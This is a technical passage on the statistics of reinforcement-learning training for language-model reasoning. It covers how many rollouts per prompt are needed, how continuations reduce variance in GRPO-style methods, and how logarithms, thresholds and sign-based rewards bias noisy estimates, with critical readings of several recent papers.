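| Benefits estimated at once | Pairs needed for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 738 |
| 10 | 1,199 |
| 100 | 1,659 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 |

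Each tenfold increase in m adds 461 pairs, whereas halving ε multiplies the requirement by four. The total still becomes enormous: 1,000 prompts would take 2.1 million pairs. (When training optimises against an estimate, the KL budget plays a part similar to that of ln m.)

### Pairs that share some of their luck

If the two rewards in a pair are correlated, the variance of their difference is

σ_T² + σ_N² − 2 Cov(r_T, r_N)

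In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance from 0.49 to 0.245, so the number of rollouts needed in each mode falls from 385 to 193. The variance is lowest when the direct answer succeeds only if the reasoned one does. The difference is then 1 in a tenth of pairs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.09 and 71 pairs are enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* notes that perfect correlation can reduce the variance to zero, but two right-or-wrong rewards can be perfectly positively correlated only if their success rates are equal.

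Matching up rollouts after sampling them independently does not create correlation. The two members of a pair must share something random, such as the outcome of the event they both forecast. In an average over a benchmark, they share the difficulty of the question. Miller gives an example in which two models' scores each have variance 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is 1/24, and subtracting twice that from 1/6 leaves 1/12, so pairing halves the variance of the difference. Miller instead gives 1/9, a reduction of a third. He later uses the 1/9 to estimate that an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 0.03, which should be 727.

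### Why eight rollouts per prompt can be enough

Training does not require knowing the benefit, or even the success rate, on any particular prompt, because each update sums gradients from many prompts. With eight rollouts per mode on each prompt, 49 prompts like the running example give 392 rollouts per mode. That is enough to detect their average benefit, even though the estimate for any single prompt is nearly useless.

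Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write the expected squared error of a batch gradient as

squared bias + V/B

where V is the variance contributed by one rollout and B is the number of prompts times the number of rollouts per prompt. What matters for most optimisers is the direction of the gradient. They approximate the expected cosine similarity between the batch gradient and the true one (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) as c/√(1 + ν/B), where c is the similarity that unlimited sampling would reach and ν measures the noise. With c = 1 and an invented ν of 1,000, eight rollouts give a similarity of 0.09 and 4,096 give 0.90.

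A larger batch cannot correct bias, the c in this formula. Wei and colleagues show this by comparing GRPO with PPO, which uses a second network that reduces noise but can introduce bias through its prediction errors. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the version of PPO that relied most on that network lost its advantage as batches grew, and GRPO did better with batches of 1,024 rollouts or more.

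For a fixed number of rollouts, spreading them over more prompts also gives a better estimate of the average success rate. Let N be the total number of rollouts, K the number per prompt, τ² the variance of the success rate between prompts and σ² the average variance within a prompt. Miller's variance formula for repeated answers then becomes (Kτ² + σ²)/N, which is smallest at K = 1. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then τ² = 1/12 and σ² = 1/6, and for the same N, eight rollouts per prompt give 3.3 times the variance of one per prompt. GRPO needs at least two per prompt because it compares rollouts of the same prompt.

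Two samples per prompt can be enough in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in a study called "It Takes Two", GRPO with two rollouts per prompt matched or beat GRPO with sixteen on most reasoning benchmarks. It attributes this to GRPO learning from the contrast between a better and a worse response, which does not require an accurate estimate of the success rate. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 rollouts on 7-billion-parameter models and found small groups preferable at low compute budgets and large ones at high budgets.

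Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found the same pattern over a much wider range. With 32 problems per batch, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off, and 2,048 rollouts did no better than 512. They attribute the gain from more rollouts on hard problems to finding rare successes. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and so give no gradient, compared with 0.6% of groups of 512. *SALT* (2026) offers a reason for the levelling off. In its experiments, independent gradient information grew less than proportionally as rollouts per prompt increased from 2 to 256, because many gradients were redundant or cancelled out.

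### Decisions about single prompts

Averaging no longer helps when an algorithm decides separately for each prompt. Suppose a rule turns thinking on wherever the estimated benefit exceeds 0.05. With eight rollouts in each mode, it turns thinking on for 56.3% of prompts like the running example, where thinking helps, and for 40.2% of prompts where both modes succeed half the time and thinking is wasted. With 385 rollouts in each mode, the figures would be 92% and 8%.

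Adding more prompts does not change these error rates. If 1,000 prompts each have a benefit of 0.10, the rule with eight rollouts turns thinking off for about 437 of them, no matter how precisely the average benefit is estimated from all 1,000. The right standard for a rule that has to be correct on most individual prompts is therefore 385 rollouts per mode, or the stricter simultaneous bound.

### Rewards for single reasoning steps

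Some methods estimate the benefit of each step in a thought. In *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025) wanted to discourage steps that lengthen a thought without improving the answer. They cut the thought at words such as "however", "so" and "wait", typically into 10 to 20 pieces. At each cut they end the thought, sample five answers and record the share A_i that are correct. The reward for a step is the change in this share since the previous cut, A_i − A_{i−1}.

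If a step has no effect and accuracy is p both before and after it, this difference has a mean of zero and a variance of 2p(1 − p)/5. At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.32 and the two counts of correct answers out of five differ 75% of the time, so three quarters of useless steps get a reward or a penalty by chance. That proportion falls to 54% at p = 0.9 and 9% at p = 0.99. Detecting a step that raises accuracy from 50% to 60% would still take 385 answers on each side.

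Yue and colleagues report that the difference is zero at most positions. When a step has no effect, the two measured success rates are equal more than half the time only if accuracy is above about 91% or below about 9%, so the model was probably almost sure to succeed or fail at most positions. The noise is then concentrated in the remaining positions, where the answer is still in doubt and a good step would matter most.

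Because so many differences were zero and left little to learn from, the method adds a look-ahead. A step with a difference of zero receives the next non-zero difference within four steps, multiplied by 0.7 for each step of distance. With five answers, the smallest possible change is 0.2, far above the 0.00001 threshold for "non-zero", so every chance difference counts. A spurious gain of 0.2 also gives 0.14 to the step just before it if that step's difference is zero. The look-ahead also undoes a useful cancellation. Without it, an overestimate of the accuracy A_i adds to one step's reward and subtracts the same amount from the next, so the rewards along a thought add up to the last accuracy minus the first.

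The method still worked. On the 2024 AIME, it shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses from 12,605 tokens to 7,065, while accuracy went from 28.8% to 29.2%. PPO without step rewards shortened them only to 11,111 tokens, and plain differences without the look-ahead to 8,638. Averaging over many thoughts evidently made up for rewards that were far too noisy to judge any one step. The reason the responses became shorter is less clear. A useless step has an expected difference of zero, so plain differences do not penalise it on average. Penalising steps that made the answer worse may account for some of the reduction.

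### Giving prompts different numbers of rollouts

The variance formula can also be used to divide rollouts among prompts. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that under RLOO, if rewards are uncorrelated with the size of the gradients, the noise in a prompt's gradient is proportional to p(1 − p)/(n − 1), where p is the success rate and n the number of rollouts. For a fixed total number of rollouts, the total noise is lowest when n − 1 is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), within upper and lower limits. With sixteen rollouts for two prompts whose success rates are 50% and 5%, this rule gives eleven to the first and five to the second, which lowers the total noise by 13% compared with eight each.

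The VIP method has to predict p before it samples, so it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here assumes similar prompts have similar success rates. It updates the predictions after each batch. Rough predictions are good enough for much of the range, since √(p(1 − p)) varies only between 0.4 and 0.5 for success rates from 20% to 80%.

The reported gains are much larger than a saving of this size would suggest. With an average of eight rollouts per prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with RLOO got 3.4% of its attempts at 2024 AIME problems right under equal allocation and 9.7% under VIP. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 18.3% to 30.6%. Most other comparisons also favoured VIP, but for the 7-billion-parameter model with RLOO, the share of 2025 problems solved at least once was 45% under equal allocation and 34% under VIP. Each contest has only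 30 problems. Nguyen and colleagues also tried giving more rollouts to prompts with low variance, the reverse of what their theory recommends. That also beat equal allocation on the 2024 problems, with 4.9% of attempts correct. Some of the improvement over equal allocation may therefore be chance variation between training runs.

*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the extra rollouts to very easy and very hard prompts. Its method, AdaRoll-GRPO, starts with no information about any success rate, updates its estimates after every reward and chooses the next prompt so as to raise the lowest reward variance in the batch. It improved test accuracy over equal allocation in all 42 comparisons, by 0.15 to 11.2 percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with GRPO scored 48.6% on the MATH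 benchmark, up from 42.6% with equal allocation.

Both methods can help because they have different goals. A group in which every rollout fails adds no noise to the gradient, so VIP's goal gives little reason to allocate more rollouts to it, but the group also adds no information. At a success rate of 5%, 77% of groups of five contain no success, compared with 57% of groups of eleven. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues compare AdaRoll only with equal allocation, so their results do not show which goal is better.

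The methods also differ in what happens when a prediction is wrong. VIP fixes the number of rollouts before sampling them, so a poor prediction wastes computation but leaves the RLOO gradient unbiased, provided each prompt keeps the same weight. AdaRoll checks rewards as they arrive and tends to stop sampling a prompt once it has produced both successes and failures. Stopping this way biases the measured success rate. In the simplest case, sampling a prompt until its first success, a true rate of 10% would be measured as 26% on average.

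## Scoring one chain of thought by several continuations

Most of the methods described so far sample extra complete rollouts, each with its own thought. We can also keep a thought and resample only the answer, which takes little computation when answers are much shorter than thoughts. A continuation is an answer, or the rest of a response, sampled from a fixed earlier part of a rollout. Yue and colleagues used continuations to score single steps, and several newer methods use them to score a whole thought.

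### What averaging removes

Suppose the model samples K thoughts for one prompt and M answers after each thought. (K is a count here, not the KL budget.) The score p̂_i of thought i is the share of its M answers that are right. Given the thought, each answer succeeds with probability p(z_i), so the score has mean p(z_i) and variance p(z_i)(1 − p(z_i))/M. The law of total variance then gives

Var(p̂_i) = V_B + V_W/M

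where V_B = Var[p(z)] is the variance between thoughts and V_W = E[p(z)(1 − p(z))] is the average variance within a thought. Sampling more answers shrinks only the second term. In the mathematics problem from the first section, half the thoughts succeed 90% of the time and half 30%, so V_B is 0.09 and V_W is 0.15. Four answers per thought lower the variance of a score from 0.24 to 0.1275, and no number of answers can lower it below 0.09. That remainder is the real difference between good and bad thoughts, which training needs.

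VeriFree's probability reward is the limit of scoring a chain of thought by infinitely many sampled answers. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) proves that using this limit cannot raise the variance of the gradient. How much the variance falls depends on the size of V_W. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) split the variance of policy gradients in a similar way and found that, in the task examined, a more elaborate baseline could remove only a small component of that variance.

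Averaging leaves the expected gradient for the thought unchanged:

E[p̂_i ∇log π(z_i | x)] = E[ E(p̂_i | z_i) ∇log π(z_i | x) ] = E[p(z_i) ∇log π(z_i | x)]

M does not appear on the right-hand side. A leave-one-out baseline doesn't change this, because it uses only the scores of other thoughts, but dividing by the standard deviation introduces a dependence on M. In the mathematics problem, the scores in a large group have a standard deviation of 0.49 with one answer per thought and 0.36 with four. A good thought is on average 0.3 above the mean in both cases, but its average advantage rises from 0.61 to 0.84. A method that averages the scores of each thought's answers and then standardises therefore also takes larger steps on the thoughts.

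### Dividing a budget between thoughts and answers

Let B = K × M be the total number of answers. For B = 8, the table gives the standard errors of three estimates in the mathematics problem. The last column is for a toy policy whose single parameter sets the chance of a good thought, currently 50%. The true gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.15, and the gradient estimate uses a leave-one-out baseline.

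| Thoughts × answers | Score of one thought | Success rate on the prompt | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 1 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 4 × 2 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 × 4 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Sampling several answers per thought makes each thought's score more accurate, but it makes the estimates of the success rate and the gradient less accurate. The variance of the estimated success rate is V_B/K + V_W/B, so for a fixed B it rises as the number of thoughts, K, falls. The gradient estimate becomes less accurate because each thought's baseline is computed from fewer other thoughts.

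The variance argument for repeating answers therefore depends on how much time they take. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, timed both options on mathematics. A training step took 111 seconds with four thoughts and one answer each, 225 seconds with sixteen thoughts and one answer each, and 133 seconds with four thoughts and four answers each. Twelve more complete rollouts added 114 seconds and twelve more answers added 22, so an extra rollout took about five times as long as an extra answer. At these timings, four thoughts with four answers each take about as long as six ordinary rollouts, and the standard error of the toy gradient is 0.083, compared with 0.095 for the six rollouts.

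Clinical researchers face the same choice when they can take several measurements from each patient. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives a formula for the best number of measurements, which in the present notation is

M = √( (c/s) × (V_W/V_B) )

where c is the cost of a thought and s the cost of an answer. This minimises the error in the success rate for a given total cost. With c/s = 4.3, as in the timings above, and the variances of the mathematics problem, the best M is 2.7.

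### GRPO-MA

The method Wang, Huang and colleagues timed is GRPO-MA (GRPO with multi-answer). It standardises the K thought scores to get an advantage for each thought, and separately standardises all K × M rewards to get an advantage for each answer. It trains each thought's tokens on the thought's advantage and each answer's tokens on the answer's advantage. In the mathematics experiments, the "thought" is only a plan, and each answer contains the full calculation.

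The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics for the first two tests and on code for HumanEval.

| Thoughts × answers | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 1 | 2.1% | 62.5% | 56.1% |
| 16 × 1 | 2.9% | 65.1% | 57.8% |
| 4 × 4 | 3.4% | 70.6% | 58.7% |

On a simulated robot task where success was rare, sampling four answers per thought raised the success rate on familiar kinds of object from 10.8% to 31.4%. With the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the three settings scored almost the same on mathematics (17.5%, 17.9% and 18.1%), but 4 × 4 took just over half as long per step as 16 × 1.

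Wang, Huang and colleagues explain the gains with a first-order approximation. As K grows with M fixed, the error variance of a thought's standardised advantage approaches p(z)(1 − p(z))/(M V_B), which is above zero. As M grows, it falls towards zero. They conclude that several answers per thought are "potentially necessary" for accurate thought advantages. This is right for the score of one thought, because sampling other thoughts doesn't show how often that one succeeds. But an update sums over many thoughts, and independent errors tend to cancel. In the toy example, the gradient's standard error is 0.052 with sixteen thoughts and one answer each, and 0.083 with four thoughts and four answers each.

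So if the lead of 4 × 4 over 16 × 1 is real, something other than variance must have contributed to it. The loss function may be one such factor. GRPO averages over all the tokens of a response, whereas GRPO-MA averages over the thought and the answer separately and gives them equal weight. If a thought has 900 tokens and an answer 100, each answer token counts ten times as much as under GRPO. For the comparison with 4 × 1, another possible explanation is that sampling extra answers produces more successes. On the robot task, the share of prompts with at least one success rose from 38% to 85%, and a prompt with no successes gives no gradient from correctness.

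Wang, Huang and colleagues also count gradient spikes, which are steps where the gradient's size exceeds ten times its average over the training run. In mathematics they counted 5 with 4 × 1, 13 with 8 × 1, 15 with 16 × 1 and 5 with 4 × 4. Adding independent thoughts should make a gradient less noisy, so the rise from 5 to 15 suggests that the count is a poor measure of variance.

### Latent Thought Credit

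*Latent Thought Credit* applies the same scheme to thoughts that are not text. At each step of the thought, the model receives a weighted mixture of token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), plus random noise so that the thoughts differ. The method freezes the context after each thought, samples M answers and computes separate advantages for thoughts and answers, as GRPO-MA does. It also adds a matching objective, which pulls the model's noise-free thoughts towards the sampled ones that scored well.

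To measure the two variances, the experimenters sampled four thoughts for each of 256 GSM8K prompts and 40 answers after each thought. They used eight of each thought's answers for the estimates and the other 32 as a reference.

| Policy | Between thoughts | Within a thought |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0244 | 0.0376 |
| After training | 0.0043 | 0.0568 |

The between-thought figures are probably too high, because averages of 32 answers also differ by chance. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) analyses the bias and variance of this kind of estimate in general. If the published figures haven't been corrected for this, subtracting V_W/32 from the figure after training leaves about 0.0025, which is less than a twentieth of the variance within a thought.

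The errors in the scores were close to what the formula predicts. After training, the mean squared difference from the reference was 0.058 with one answer and 0.0093 with eight, while V_W/M plus the noise in the reference gives 0.059 and 0.0089. Ranking the thoughts remained hard, however. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 0, using eight answers instead of one lowered the error from 0.38 to 0.26 before training, but only from 0.47 to 0.44 after it, because the thoughts then differed too little in quality.

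These are the GSM8K accuracies for different ways of dividing the budget, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Budget B | Thoughts K | Answers M | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 82.27% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 82.59% |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 84.46% |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 82.49% |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | 84.52% |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 85.15% |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 83.10% |

With a budget of 8 answers, two thoughts with four answers each scored almost two percentage points higher than four thoughts with two each. With a budget of 16, four thoughts with four answers each did best. Accuracy depends mostly on M, the number of answers per thought. The three runs with two answers per thought all scored between 82.5% and 83.1%, even though one used four times as many thoughts as another.

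The toy gradient would favour more thoughts, but this method differs from it in two ways that make accurate scores more valuable. First, with only two thoughts, standardisation gives them equal and opposite advantages however large the gap between their scores, so only their order matters. If one thought succeeds 90% of the time and the other 30%, the better one scores higher 63% of the time with one answer each and 95% of the time with four. Second, the matching objective depends on identifying which thoughts to imitate. When the experimenters removed this objective but kept four answers per thought, accuracy fell to 81.35%, below the 82.71% of ordinary GRPO, so averaging alone did not produce the improvement over GRPO.

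Small differences in the table mean little, because GSM8K's 1,319 test questions give each accuracy a standard error of about one percentage point and every figure comes from the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) observed. GRPO-MA had mixed results when *Latent Thought Credit* compared it with GRPO at the same budget. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it scored half a point higher than GRPO on GSM8K and three points lower on MATH.

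The best division may also depend on the model. In *TreeAdv*, Cao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) divided sixteen rollouts per question among one, two or four trees, which branch where the model is most uncertain about the next token. For a model that had learned to follow instructions, a single tree worked best. For a base model, which had only been pretrained, four trees reached the highest accuracy, and accuracy with a single tree stopped improving early. They suggest that base models gain more from exploring different starts.

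### NVIDIA's double rollouts

Continuations can begin before a long reasoning trace ends. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) sample an ordinary rollout, keep the first 90% of its thinking, and sample eight continuations from there. The mean reward of the eight replaces the reward of the original rollout. Each continuation produces only the last tenth of the thinking and an answer, so the eight together roughly double the computation used for rollouts.

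Qian and colleagues motivate their work with a measurement on two 30-billion-parameter models. When a short rollout had solved a hard problem, continuations from its first 90% succeeded only 74% of the time on average. Many wrong rollouts also had continuations that reached the right answer. They conclude that GRPO often reinforces lucky guesses, particularly when it also rewards short responses.

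A figure like 74% can arise without unusual guessing, though. In the mathematics problem from the first section, three quarters of the correct rollouts come from good thoughts and one quarter from bad ones, so new answers after the same thoughts succeed 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75% of the time. On a hard problem, a trace that leads to success 74% of the time is probably much better than average and deserves a positive advantage. The measurement shows that V_W is large for these rollouts, so a single reward overstates how good they are.

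The main comparison trained Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B on mathematics problems:

| Method | Rollout computation per step | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 90.0% | 88.3% | 89.6% |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 1 | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| GRPO, 128 rollouts | 8 | 90.8% | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| Double rollouts, 16 × 8 | about 2 | 92.1% | 93.8% | 95.4% |

Double rollouts and GRPO with 16 rollouts both peaked at step 30, so double rollouts used about twice the computation in total. In the three other settings, which used a Qwen model or coding problems, double rollouts peaked after 16 to 30 steps, compared with 44 or 45 for GRPO, but the gains were smaller. The Qwen model scored 90.0% on AIME 2026 with double rollouts, 89.0% with GRPO using 16 rollouts, and 87.5% with GRPO using 128. In coding, double rollouts scored highest with both models on the older of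 two test sets, but not on the newer one.

### Where to cut

Qian and colleagues varied the share of the thinking that the method keeps:

| Share kept | AIME 2026 | Average of the three contests |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | Training made the model worse | Training made the model worse |
| 50% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| 75% | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| 90% | 95.4% | 93.8% |
| 99% | 90.6% | 91.4% |

If the method keeps none of the trace, all sixteen scores estimate the model's success rate on the prompt, which measures the prompt's difficulty and contains no information about the individual thoughts. At a success rate of 60%, averages of eight continuations vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.17. Standardising turns these differences into advantages of normal size, so the updates fit noise. If the method keeps 99% of the trace, the kept part often already contains the final answer. The continuations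 then repeat it, their mean is close to the original score of 0 or 1, and the method is nearly equivalent to GRPO.

Between these extremes, V_B grows with the length of the part that the method keeps. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that V_B never falls as the cut moves later. Its method, BPO, trains agents in software environments whose state a program can save and restore. BPO samples several continuations from a saved state and compares each with the others. These continuations share the same past, so V_B drops out of their advantages, and the step right after the cut gets a less noisy, unbiased score. With the same number of scored rollouts, BPO achieved success rates 3.6 to 6.1 points higher than GRPO and RLOO.

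Where the chain is cut also determines which tokens receive a useful training signal. BPO passes its advantages back to steps before the cut, but those advantages average zero given the shared prefix. Steps before the first cut therefore receive only noise. The proof that the step after the cut gets an unbiased score therefore does not extend to the full gradient, although the paper claims it does.

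Double rollouts have the opposite problem. The continuations do not depend on how the original rollout ended, so for the tokens after the cut, their mean reward acts like a baseline and has no effect on the expected gradient. Without a correction, the method would train the model's thinking but not what it writes afterwards. GRPO-MA and *Latent Thought Credit* avoid this by giving answers their own advantages.

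### Whether less noise explains the gain

Qian and colleagues solve the problem of the ending differently. If a rollout has a positive advantage after rescoring but its own answer is wrong, they replace it with one of its correct continuations. Every response that training makes more probable then ends with a correct answer. They report that this helps but give no scores without it, so its share of the gain is unknown.

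The number of continuations was the subject of another experiment:

| Continuations | AIME 2026 | Average of the three contests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| 8 | 95.4% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 95.2% | 93.2% |

The row for one continuation is ordinary GRPO, with the same scores as before. It uses no second sampling or replacement, so going from one continuation to two adds both of these as well as averaging. On AIME 2026, this step accounted for 3.1 of the 3.9 points gained with eight continuations, although two continuations only halve the within-thought variance. A run with one fresh continuation per rollout, including replacement, would have separated the effect of averaging from that of the other two changes.

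GRPO with 128 rollouts gives the best evidence against noise as the main explanation. It scores as many answers per prompt as double rollouts, but from eight times as many independent thoughts, so its gradient should be less noisy. It still did no better overall than GRPO with 16 rollouts. Gradient noise was therefore probably not what limited GRPO here, unless the larger groups needed a different learning rate.

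Each continuation is limited to a tenth of the original thinking length, plus 1,000 tokens for mathematics or 4,000 for code. A sound trace that is still far from an answer when it is cut may therefore score badly, which rewards thinking that is nearly finished by that point.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. For every method, Qian and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest total score on the same three contests they report, which inflates the results because the scores are noisy. A difference of 3.9 points on AIME 2026 is little more than one of its 30 problems. GRPO-MA's results in mathematics and code do not have this selection bias, because Wang, Huang and colleagues tested the last checkpoint of each run.

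## How logarithms, thresholds and filtering turn noise into bias

Extra rollouts and continuations make an estimate less noisy, and summing the estimates over many prompts cancels much of the remaining noise. This cancelling works only if each estimate enters the sum unaltered. Many training methods first take a logarithm, cut off negative values, keep only the sign of a difference, or drop some groups of rollouts. Each of these steps can turn an unbiased estimate into a biased one.

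Suppose an estimate is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its mean is 0. If a method replaces negative values with zero, the mean becomes 0.5. If it discards them, the mean of the remaining values is 1. The average of f(X) is guaranteed to equal f of the average only when f is a straight line. By Jensen's inequality, a function that curves downwards, such as the logarithm, gives an average that is too low, and one that curves upwards gives an average that is too high. Filtering has a similar effect, because the estimates that a method keeps have the right mean only if the decision to keep them is uncorrelated with their values. More rollouts per prompt usually shrink such a bias because they make each estimate less noisy, but a larger batch of prompts does not remove it.

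### The logarithm and Jensen's gap

RLP and Rational Metareasoning score each thought by the log-probability of the reference answer. The success rate with reasoning is the average of the probability p(z) over thoughts, so its logarithm should come after the averaging. Scoring thoughts one at a time takes the logarithm first. Let p be the average of p(z) over all thoughts and p̂ its mean over G sampled ones. Near p, the logarithm is approximately

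log p̂ ≈ log p + (p̂ − p)/p − (p̂ − p)²/(2p²)

On average the middle term is zero and (p̂ − p)² equals Var[p(z)]/G, which gives

E[log p̂] ≈ log p − Var[p(z)]/(2Gp²)

This shortfall, known as Jensen's gap, can reverse a comparison. Suppose half of a model's thoughts give the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, while a direct answer is right with probability 0.4. Reasoning raises the success rate from 0.4 to 0.5, a benefit of log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 nats. But the average log-probability after a single thought is (log 0.9 + log 0.1)/2 = −1.20, so the direct answer scores higher by this measure, at log 0.4 = −0.92.

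| Thoughts averaged before the logarithm | Apparent benefit of reasoning (nats) | Jensen's gap, exact | Jensen's gap, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.29 | −0.51 | −0.32 |
| 2 | −0.03 | −0.26 | −0.16 |
| 4 | +0.12 | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| 8 | +0.18 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Unlimited | +0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The direct answer involves no sampled thought, so log 0.4 is exact and the whole gap counts against reasoning. This does no harm in RLP and Rational Metareasoning, where the comparison with the direct answer cancels anyway. A rule that turned reasoning on only where the average log-probability reward was positive would turn it off here. That is a mistake if the goal is to give right answers more often, but not if the model has to state a probability after one thought, as in forecasting, because saying 0.9 or 0.1 at random is worse on the logarithmic score than always saying 0.4.

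The logarithm of a measured success rate is minus infinity when no rollout succeeds. At a true success rate of 10%, this happens in 43% of groups of eight rollouts. Methods that use a logarithm therefore compute the probability of a reference answer after each thought instead of counting successes.

### JEPO's multi-sample objective

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, reduce the gap by averaging before they take the logarithm. Their method, JEPO, maximises

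E[ log( (p(z₁) + … + p(z_G))/G ) ]

where p(z) is the probability of the whole reference answer after thought z. This objective never exceeds log p. It rises towards log p as G grows. With one thought, the gap equals the KL divergence from the thoughts that the model samples to the thoughts it would have sampled given that the answer came out right. In the example, the model samples good and bad thoughts 50:50, right answers follow them 90:10, and the divergence between these two distributions is 0.51, as in the table.

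JEPO's gradient has one part for thoughts and one for answers. Each thought's credit is the logarithm of the group's mean probability of the reference answer minus the logarithm of the mean for the other thoughts, which measures what the thought adds to the group. If four thoughts give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the good thought gets log 0.3 − log 0.1 = 1.10, and each bad one gets log 0.3 − log 0.367 = −0.20. Under the single-thought objective with a leave-one-out baseline, the credits would be 2.20 and −0.73, so JEPO penalises a bad thought relatively less when another thought in the group is good. The part for answers trains the model to give the reference answer after each thought, weighted by the probability that the thought gives that answer. The good thought therefore gets 75% of the weight, instead of 25% under the single-thought objective.

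JEPO reduces the bias but adds noise, because each thought's credit now depends on the whole group. It also reintroduces some bias by dividing the credits by their standard deviation and clipping them to between −1 and 1. In the example, clipping roughly halves the good thought's credit.

Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on the MATH dataset. When both objectives used four thoughts per prompt, the multi-sample objective reached a higher training reward than the single-thought objective at the same KL divergence from the starting model. On test questions, it did about as well as reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers. Raising G from 1 to 8 further improved the trade-off between reward and divergence, but more thoughts also reduce noise, so the comparison at four thoughts is better evidence that the objective itself helps. The 70-billion-parameter model reached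 about 70% test accuracy, modestly higher than when it was trained with the checker.

### Rewarding only gains

A designer who doesn't want to punish a model for thinking might reward the estimated benefit when it is positive and give zero otherwise. If a thought is useless and the estimate Δ̂ is normally distributed around zero with standard error s, its average reward is

E[max(0, Δ̂)] = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.4s

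When only gains are rewarded, with eight rollouts in each mode and a success rate of 50% in both, s is 0.25 and useless thinking receives an average reward of 0.10. This equals the true benefit in the running example, where rewarding only gains raises the average reward from 0.10 to 0.16. Thinking that lowers the success rate from 50% to 40% still receives an average reward of 0.06.

A bonus that was the same for every rollout would cancel in a group-relative advantage, but not in a rule that compares the reward with the compute used for thinking. The bonus also varies with the noise. If both modes succeed 90% of the time, s falls to 0.15 and the bonus to 0.06, so the rule overestimates the benefit of thinking most where results are least predictable. More rollouts reduce this bias slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, whereas Jensen's gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 385 rollouts in each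 mode, thinking that doesn't help still gets a bonus of 0.014.

Splitting the sample avoids the problem for useless thoughts. One set of rollouts decides whether to pay the reward, and a second, independent set decides how much. The second estimate averages zero whatever the first one was. (Labels that take the best of several noisy scores have the same upward bias as the positive part.)

### Rewarding the direction of a difference

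He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, use only the sign of an estimated difference. Their method, CARE, asks whether longer or shorter reasoning works better on each question. It samples 16 responses, sorts them by length and compares the accuracy of the longer eight with that of the shorter eight. The reward for response i is

y_i + d × L_i/L_max

where y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L_i is the length and L_max the limit of 6,144 tokens. The direction d is +1 if the longer half was more accurate, −1 if the shorter half was, and 0 if they tied.

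Suppose that long responses to some question succeed 60% of the time and short ones 50%. If the rollouts within each half behave like independent draws, this is the earlier comparison of eight against eight. The average of d is the chance of a correct sign minus the chance of a wrong one, 0.563 − 0.255 = 0.31, so the error weakens the push towards longer responses but does not reverse it. If both halves succeed half the time, d is non-zero in 80% of groups, but it is +1 and −1 equally often, so on average it does not reward length, whereas the positive part would.

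Noise does distort the size of the push. The true direction is +1 whether the longer half is better by one percentage point or by fifty. With few rollouts, noise makes the average push small when the difference is small. With more rollouts, the push gets closer to full strength.

Each response also influences the direction that then changes its own reward. Take again the case where length makes no difference and half of all responses succeed. In the longer half, d averages +0.20 for a correct response and −0.20 for a wrong one. In the shorter half, the signs are reversed. A correct response therefore earns more if it is long than if it is short, though the average reward is the same for both lengths. Computing d from other responses would remove this effect.

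He, Zhou and colleagues tested the stability of d by recomputing it from 8 of the 16 responses. For their three Qwen3 models, the result agreed with the original 93% to 95% of the time, but only 74% to 75% of the time when the original was non-zero. The overall rate is high mainly because most questions have a direction of zero. The two rates imply that at least 73% do, presumably because the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails them. The test also measures agreement with the 16-response direction, which is itself often wrong.

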